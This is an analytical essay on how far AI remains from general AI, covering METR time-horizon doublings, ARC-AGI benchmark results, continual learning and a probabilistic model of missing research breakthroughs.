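The share of the distance covered since year 1 also varies, from 94% by score to 75% by log-odds and 36% by odds. If progress continued at the latest year's rate, the developer would reach the threshold in five months by score, one year by log-odds or almost three years by odds. Every column ranks the models in the same order, and nothing in the test results makes one column the true measure of capability.

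### Units that keep their size

The best reply to Lewis is that counting the remaining effort requires only a threshold and a way to measure the effort of reaching it, not an interval scale of capability. If the developer's year 5 model is the first to score 98%, it reaches the threshold on the same day, and after the same amount of computation, on all three axes. Half the compute needed to reach the threshold is a definite quantity, even though "half the capability" may have no fixed meaning.

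Compute, working time and money all have units of constant size and a true zero. Lewis accepts that effective compute is useful for comparing the efficiency of training methods, but he objects to treating a model with ten times the effective compute as ten times as capable. An estimate of effort doesn't need that assumption. Hours of human work are also a clear unit, though how many a task takes depends on who does it.

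But a valid unit of capability doesn't show where the threshold for general AI is. Lewis points out that Cotra, Davidson and Aschenbrenner each had to assume that a certain amount of compute would be enough, and that the rest of each calculation depends on this assumption. Forecasters also have to choose a curve before models reach the threshold. They can test that choice against later results, as Epoch AI did in April, but only over the few months or years for which results exist.

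Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad summary of AI progress, because they measure things people already care about. Todd makes a similar case for revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and considers it harder to game than any benchmark. He found that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue has distortions too, including subsidised prices and the time customers take to change how they work. Lewis notes that revenue has grown exponentially while effects on employment remain hard to see.

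The price of renting AI chips may offer a rough marker for AGI, which the ECI lacks. Todd reasons that if AI could fully replace a remote worker while chips were still scarce, companies would bid up the rent of a chip towards what they pay such a worker, around $50 an hour in the United States. In spring 2026, an Nvidia H100 rented for about $2 an hour. Rents had usually fallen by some 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. A chip shortage would raise rents even if models stopped improving, and a glut could keep rents low after AGI arrived, so the price is useful only alongside evidence of what the models can do.

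## Time horizons: counting doublings in task length

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely researchers and business people share the resulting chart. It quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called the test behind the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". If anyone knew what horizon general AI requires, the remaining gap would be the number of doublings needed to reach it.

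### From human timings to a curve

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled METR's original set of 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files contains a list of commands. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning. A computer scores every task.

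The researchers then timed skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, as they worked on the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that limits the influence of very slow attempts. The timed work took 2,529 hours in total. On tasks longer than a minute, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

Next, each model attempts the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, in which a model gets six independent tries at each task and reviewers check for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, the same S-shaped function that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index:

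chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the chance of success is 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

A fivefold difference implies a β of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete 92% of one-hour tasks, but its 99% horizon would be under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

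On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every task. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and models usually finish several times faster.

### The series so far

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
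|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2–7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
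| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March 2026, so its current values for some of the earlier models may differ slightly.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found a similar doubling time over the whole period, 196 days, but a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new tasks caused part of this acceleration; on the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which increased the measured growth between them.

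METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but fit the earlier series. An increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to 40 hours is 5.3 doublings, and Astra came out about 18 months after Sonnet, which gives about three and a half months per doubling.

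That is well ahead of the original forecast by Kwa and colleagues, who extrapolated from their trend that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 40 hours to a working month takes about two doublings, which would take about seven months at the recent rate.

### Counting the doublings

Suppose AGI needs a time horizon of one work year, about 2,000 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours is 28,800 times GPT-2's two seconds, or about 15 doublings. Going from 16 hours to a work year would take another 125-fold increase, or about 7 doublings, roughly half as many as it took to get from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview.

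The result is different at 80% success. GPT-2's 80% horizon rounds to zero, so the count has to start with GPT-3, at 2 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 1 hour 10 minutes, 11 doublings later. Reaching a horizon of one work year would take about another 11, as many as the field has covered since GPT-3.

The November figure changes both counts. The reported numbers don't include METR's 80% horizon for Astra, but it is probably 4 to 8 hours. This range assumes that the 80% horizon is between a tenth of the 50% horizon, as for Opus 4.6, and a fifth, as in the original paper.

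| Success rate and model | Horizon | Doublings so far | Doublings left to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours | 14.8 | 7.0 |
| 50%, GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 16.1 | 5.6 |
| 80%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 hours | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| 80%, GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 4–8 hours | 12.8–13.8 | 8.0–9.0 |

By the newest figures, the number of doublings remaining is about a third of the number so far at 50% success, and roughly 60% to 70% of it at 80% success. Requiring a higher success rate would add doublings, and work where mistakes have serious consequences may need a rate far above 80%.

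Errors in the horizons have a smaller effect on the number of doublings remaining, because the count is logarithmic. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, but the remaining count only ranges from 8.6 to 4.9. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human timings, which METR treats as exact. If the timings were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short, which is 1.2 doublings. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

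The count also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

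This makes the remaining distance look larger. About four of the 16 past doublings fall within the easy stretch, and without them the 5.6 doublings still to come would equal nearly half the number of past doublings instead of a third. The easy stretch may also explain some of the acceleration, since the best models crossed it between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

### How long a task general AI must be able to do

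The 2,000-hour figure is a convention, and there is a good argument that it is too high. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully split the work of finding one bug, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A program that takes a day to write has separable parts, but they keep affecting one another. For a month-long project, a team would normally write a plan and give each member a piece.

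Cotra, who now works at METR, suspects that most software projects lasting many months are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, AI that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. She thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work into pieces that workers can do without that understanding might itself take two months. Some tasks also can't be divided, such as a mathematician's year-long work on a single conjecture.

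METR similarly counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team needs instead of the time one person needs, which would stop divisible projects from counting as very long tasks.

The next table starts from 40 hours and shows how much depends on the choice. The third column assumes every doubling takes 3.6 months, and the fourth assumes each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

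| Required horizon | Doublings left | Months at a constant rate | Months if doublings speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| One month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Two months (333 hours) | 3.1 | 11 | 10 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 | 16 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.0 | 39 | 25 |
| No limit | infinite | never | 36 |

Someone who accepts Cotra's argument in full would count one doubling remaining after 16, while someone who thinks AGI must be able to sustain the indivisible work of a whole career would count 11. The measurements can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns how work is organised.

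### If each doubling comes faster than the last

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. In the table's example it becomes infinite after three years, because the doubling times (3.6 months, 3.24, 2.9 and so on) add up to 36 months. An infinite horizon would mean that task length no longer affects whether the model succeeds. Shrinking doubling times barely change the forecast dates for nearby thresholds but bring those for distant ones much closer, so the forecast depends less on which threshold is chosen.

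Cotra argues that if very long tasks are mostly collections of shorter ones, each doubling beyond a few weeks should be easier than the last. Fithian did not find that doublings got easier at the long end of METR's January task set, though few tasks in that set take longer than a working day.

It is not yet clear whether doublings will keep getting faster. When METR compared curves using models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Doublings have come faster since. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. But a single change to a faster constant rate would also produce a decline like this, and Epoch AI's comparison of curves in April 2026 slightly favoured that explanation. The 3.6 months reported in November is about 110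 days, longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. The two sets of tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that progress slowed, but continuing acceleration would be expected to shorten the doubling time.

The pace could also fall. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, attributed the recent growth of about tenfold a year to reinforcement learning and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers can quickly multiply their spending on reinforcement learning while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. If the old seven-month doubling time returned, the 5.6 doublings needed to reach a work year would take more than three years instead of 20 months.

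### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, which most real work lacks. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes mid-task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but performance improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau.

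Prior knowledge also affects the number of doublings left. METR's professionals start each task without prior knowledge of it, like a new employee or a freelancer. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on some real problems from METR's own software. A task that takes a freelancer 40 hours might therefore take an experienced colleague 2 to 8 hours. If AGI has to complete a project that takes such a colleague a year, that adds two to four doublings.

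In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap between these tests and real work is much larger, using data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI performs research tasks inside those companies. At 80% success, the horizons he would expect from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Going from 12 minutes to a work year would take more than 13 doublings, over twice as many as for Astra at 50% success.

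Naam's comparison has two weaknesses, both of which he discusses in an addendum. First, METR hadn't measured these models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Second, METR checked that a person could complete each of its original tasks, while a company's staff may ask for things that nobody could do. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on at most 80% of them.

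But impossible requests wouldn't explain his other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. METR's main reply to complaints about realism has been that models improve at similar rates on messy and clean tasks, so unrealistic tasks affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. Four months of data from one company can't refute that claim, but they are direct evidence against it. Kwa and colleagues had already acknowledged that progress might be meaningfully slower on the full range of work that software engineers do. The best models also have a horizon of about a week on METR's tasks but don't meet Epoch AI's standard for employees, so a horizon of that length is not enough to replace a person for a week.

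AGI also has to do more than write software. In a follow-up study of other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is 1,000 times shorter than software's is about ten doublings behind. The number of doublings left in software is therefore closer to a lower limit on the remaining distance, at least if AGI includes nearly all cognitive work.

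### Why the newest models are hard to measure

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If a model solves almost everything, METR has to extend the curve beyond the data, and the point where it crosses 50% depends on a few results from the longest tasks. In the January set, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the other lengths were estimates. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

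Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to keep up with progress. In January 2026, her median guess for the longest time horizon at year's end was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, she thought it would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The work-week horizon reported in November falls between the two.

METR has said since February that it must build much longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. A single human timing of a work-year task would take 2,000 hours, almost as many as all the timings in the original paper combined. About half of the attempts on METR's longer tasks failed, and it uses only successful attempts to set a task's length. Expert estimates are cheaper, but they bring back the uncertainty that timing people was supposed to remove.

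METR has used other evidence to assess Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) reported a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on information from Anthropic and a contest to train a small language model quickly. These assessments may be sound, but they don't produce a time horizon in hours that can be added to the series.

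The November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Such judgement matters for choosing what to research. A doubling count includes this work only if someone can say how long it takes a person and whether the model succeeded.

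## Missing abilities: ARC-AGI and continual learning

Estimates based on compute, test points or doublings assume that present methods will lead to general AI if developers take them far enough. Some researchers doubt this, because they think current models entirely lack certain abilities that will require new ideas, not just more compute. On this view, the remaining gap is the number of missing ideas, and the time needed to close it depends on how often researchers come up with ideas of similar importance.

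### Who holds this view

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that a machine can't learn how the physical world works by predicting text. He wants AI to learn a "world model" mainly from video and other sensory data. A world model is an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. The system would then plan by trying out actions in the simulation. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that builds such systems.

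Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the main gap is learning from experience. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models imitate what people have written, have no goal in the world against which to check whether they were right, and stop learning once people start using them. This surprised many listeners, because his 2019 essay had become a standard argument for scaling. *The Bitter Lesson* holds that methods that exploit growing computation beat those that build in human knowledge. Sutton expects language models to lose out for the same reason, since they depend on a limited supply of human text.

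Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, puts more weight on sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner learns from each example. He said in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people, and that the field once again needed research more than scale.

François Chollet built his definition of AGI around the same point. He created the ARC-AGI tests and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them. He defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a model could know everything on the internet and still not qualify. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), he and his colleagues argue that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can check their answers exactly. People can reason about things they know little about, so the foundation took the models'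 dependence on knowledge as a sign that they were missing something.

That was in April. In September, after GPT-6 Astra's results, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

The gaps on these lists overlap, which makes them hard to count. A system with a good world model could work out the consequences of an action without trying it, so it would probably need fewer examples and could also plan better. World models, sample efficiency and planning might therefore be three missing ideas or one.

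### The AAAI survey

The best-known figure for this view comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder reported in March 2025 that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sixty per cent expected that human-like thinking would need methods that are at least half symbolic. Symbolic methods work with explicit rules and symbols instead of learned connection strengths. TechSpot quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, criticising the vast investments in scaling.

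The sample was large but weighted toward academics. Van der Weij notes that 67% of the 475 respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies. Companies build nearly all frontier models. Respondents also chose which themes to answer questions on. Only 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world), and AAAI warns that this group was self-selected. If the questions on AGI were also optional, the 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

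A more serious difficulty is that "current approaches" is ambiguous. The first reasoning models were only about six months old when the report came out, and some respondents may have considered them a new approach. Someone who believed that AGI needed one modest addition to language models could have given the same answer as someone who wanted to start again from nothing. The survey is good evidence that many researchers thought something was missing in early 2025, but it doesn't measure how much. The report's chapter on embodied AI is fairly optimistic and suggests that researchers "may have some (or most?) of the building blocks" for a human-level agent in the physical world.

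### Three tests of learning something new

ARC-AGI is one way to test the missing-ideas view. Chollet designed the first version in 2019 so that memorised knowledge would help little. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must infer it and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and counting. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

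ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids, but its tasks combine several rules or apply them in sequence. The average task takes a person about five minutes, up from 30 seconds.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small computer games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to do it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, and an average person would score well below 100%.

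The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level:

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the model took)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point the foundation stops the attempt. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first three, with twice the baseline number of actions on each, scores 10%.

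### How the scores rose

| Version | Launched | Best score early on | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 81.2% with notes only, 100% with reasoning kept |

AI systems took about five years to do well on the first version of ARC-AGI. In 2020 the winning program searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Contest entries reached 53.5% in 2024, and at the end of that year OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored above 75%. AI systems took little more than a year to do well on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 89.2% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

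Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3. No frontier model scored above 0.5% at launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported only 0.43% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month.

GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in September on the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% on a second set-up, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the record grows too long. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

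The gap between the two set-ups has persisted. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with notes alone and 100% with its reasoning kept, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with notes alone and 97.5% with its reasoning kept. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with notes alone, at 81.2%.

The scoring formula gives so little credit for slow solutions that the rise looks steeper than it would in a plain count of games solved. But the low scores in spring probably came mostly from levels that models never worked out, rather than from slow play. ARC Prize found that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game, although the organization had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won.

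### Whether the gains needed new ideas

The ARC Prize Foundation launched its prize in 2024 to find out "are new ideas needed for AGI?" Results on the first version of the test are the clearest evidence that they are. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024 but hardly improved on it, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly when they had to answer without reasoning first. Letting models reason at length before answering raised the scores.

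But this new idea was fairly small. In 2022, researchers began prompting existing models to write out intermediate steps, and two years later OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to do so. Reasoning models are still language models, so developing them didn't require replacing the whole approach, which LeCun and Sutton think the field must eventually do.

Some of the gain on ARC-AGI-2 may have come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly mentioned that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had given neither the color code nor the name of the test.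 The Decoder raised this objection in the headline of *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

The foundation therefore made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the 25 public ones. Early tests suggested that this worked. Researchers at Duke University built software around three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game that the researchers had not seen. A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind, and OpenAI has published too little about Astra's training to rule this out.

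Part of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 clearly needed no new idea. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept and its older context condensed. The official set-up had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. With the two settings, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder reports, that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, but it now publishes both results.

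Evidence from the open contest supports the same conclusion. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available Chinese model and made to fit on limited hardware with no internet access. It scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than a single invention. Because the system was built for the contest, its scores show what engineers can get out of a model more than what the model would do by itself.

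World models are a harder case. While playing, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the state of each game, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and used it to plan its moves. Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this extraordinarily vindicating. He has a point, since Astra does well partly by doing what he said AI would have to do. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, its engineers did not build a separate symbolic system into Astra. If the shorthand came out of ordinary training, AI really was missing this ability but did not need a new idea to gain it.

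Systems that do build in symbols by hand still score far lower. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.5%. That is impressive for the price, but the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

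### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this when Astra came close. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and take place on a small grid. The median human attempt lasted only 7.4 minutes, so the test measures how quickly a player picks up something new but can't show whether anyone can learn a job over six months.

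The test also counts only the experience a model gains during the game. Astra needed half as many actions as a typical person, but it came to the game after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet's definition asks for human efficiency in acquiring skills, and whether Astra meets it depends on whether that earlier training counts. (People also bring a long childhood and the results of evolution.)

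Some researchers try to measure how efficiently models learn without pretraining. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on only about a thousand ARC puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. By December, a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Sample efficiency is therefore improving too, though these models can only solve puzzles.

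Efficiency can also be measured in money. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a new idea. That gap might matter most for automating research. ARC-AGI-4 also seems to set a higher standard than earlier versions, since many capable adults seldom invent anything.

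### Why models do not keep learning

Researchers now name continual learning most often as the ability that models lack. GPT-5 scored zero on it under the 2025 definition of AGI. It is Patel's main reason for expecting AGI later than many in the industry do. He argues that a new employee may be of little use in the first week but becomes valuable through months of corrections and small discoveries. A model may do better than the employee on the first day but has not improved by the hundredth.

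Developers freeze a network's connections after training, so anything new has to fit into the model's context window, which holds the text it can take into account at one time. When that text is gone, the model loses whatever it learned from it.

Developers could keep adjusting the connections after release, but this would cause several problems. The same connections store many different things, so changing them to fit a new fact can damage old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a 2025 experiment at Meta, ordinary retraining on new facts cut a model's score on an older set of questions by 89%, while a method that changed only a few selected connections cut it by 11%. Networks also tend to need many examples to learn something, and a user who corrects a mistake supplies only one. Giving each of a model's millions of users a separate version would be expensive, but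 a shared version that learned from everyone might reveal one customer's secrets to another. Developers would also have to repeat their safety tests every time the model changed.

### Three remedies and their results in 2026

The simplest remedy is to keep more in the context window. The second ARC-AGI-3 set-up does this, and it raised Astra's best score by 37 points without changing the model. Even with reasoning effort at its lowest setting above none, the score rose from 17.5% with notes to 98.0% with the reasoning kept. In the games that Astra solved both ways, it also finished 3.7 times as fast and used about half as many tokens when the reasoning was kept. So at least for short tasks, models already learn well from experience that stays in the context window.

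The method becomes less reliable over months. The record of a job grows far larger than any context window, so software has to summarize it, and the summary may omit a detail that matters later. What the model learns in one conversation also doesn't carry over to the next, or to the thousands of other copies running at the same time.

Memory files deal with both problems, because a model can reread them in any later session and share them with other copies. In Frieder's system, each agent tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then writes down the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. Alexis Fox, who led the Duke work, and her co-authors won the contest's paper prize for a related method, in which the model writes code to search a complete record of what it saw and did. In a similar set-up, Astra built small software libraries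 as it played. For a maze game, it began with a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another that predicted where the guards would walk.

A file holds only what the model wrote down. Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 99.9% with its reasoning kept, which gives an idea of how much gets lost, even on tasks that take people only minutes. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% suggests that models are getting better at taking notes. Some expertise, such as a feel for which customers will complain, may be hard to write down at all. The July results of Epoch AI's board-game test were less encouraging, but they came before Astra.

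The third remedy is to change the connections. In "test-time training", a system briefly retrains on the examples in each new puzzle before solving it. This method produced the 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's small model learns in much the same way. But the hard part is accumulating knowledge for months without losing earlier knowledge, and these systems avoid it because they train for a fixed set of puzzles and then stop. Frieder trained no connections on the test games and still scored among the leaders. When experience can be written as text, keeping it in context and files currently seems to work better than retraining.

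Nobody has yet used any of these methods to show a frontier model learning a job over several months as a person does. People disagree about whether that requires a new idea. Continual learning is only an engineering problem if good notes and long contexts are enough. But if expertise has to be stored in the model's weights, researchers still need a way to keep new training from erasing old knowledge at the scale of a frontier model.

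### From a number of ideas to a number of years

We can forecast when AGI will arrive by estimating how many breakthroughs are missing and how often breakthroughs happen. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that AGI may need one or two more. Suppose it needs two, and the second can't begin until the first is complete. To estimate the rate, we can count four past advances: the transformer in 2017, GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from a few examples in 2020, written-out reasoning in 2022, and models trained to reason in 2024. That is about one every two years over eight years.

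If such advances arrive at random, the average wait for two is 2 + 2 = 4 years. The chance of having both within *t* years is

1 − e^(−t/2) × (1 + t/2)

This gives a 26% probability within two years, 71% within five and 96% within ten. The 90% range runs from 0.7 to 9.5 years. It would be wide even if we knew the number of ideas and the rate exactly, because chance alone can make two discoveries come close together or far apart.

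Random arrival also means that the expected wait for the next advance doesn't shrink as time passes without one. If nothing comparable has appeared since the reasoning models of late 2024, that isn't surprising, since a gap of at least two years has a 37% chance.

| Assumption | Mean wait (years) | 90% range (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Two ideas in turn, one every two years | 4 | 0.7–9.5 |
| One idea | 2 | 0.1–6.0 |
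| Two ideas, sought at the same time | 3 | 0.5–7.4 |
| Three ideas in turn | 6 | 1.6–12.6 |
| Two ideas in turn, rate uncertain | 5.3 | 0.7–15 |
| Two ideas in turn, one every seven years | 14 | 2.5–33 |

The rate of advances matters more than anything else in the table, and it depends on which past advances count. If only the transformer and the reasoning models were big enough, there were two advances seven years apart, and two more should take 14 years. Even if the list of four is right, four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the top of the range from 9.5 years to about 15.

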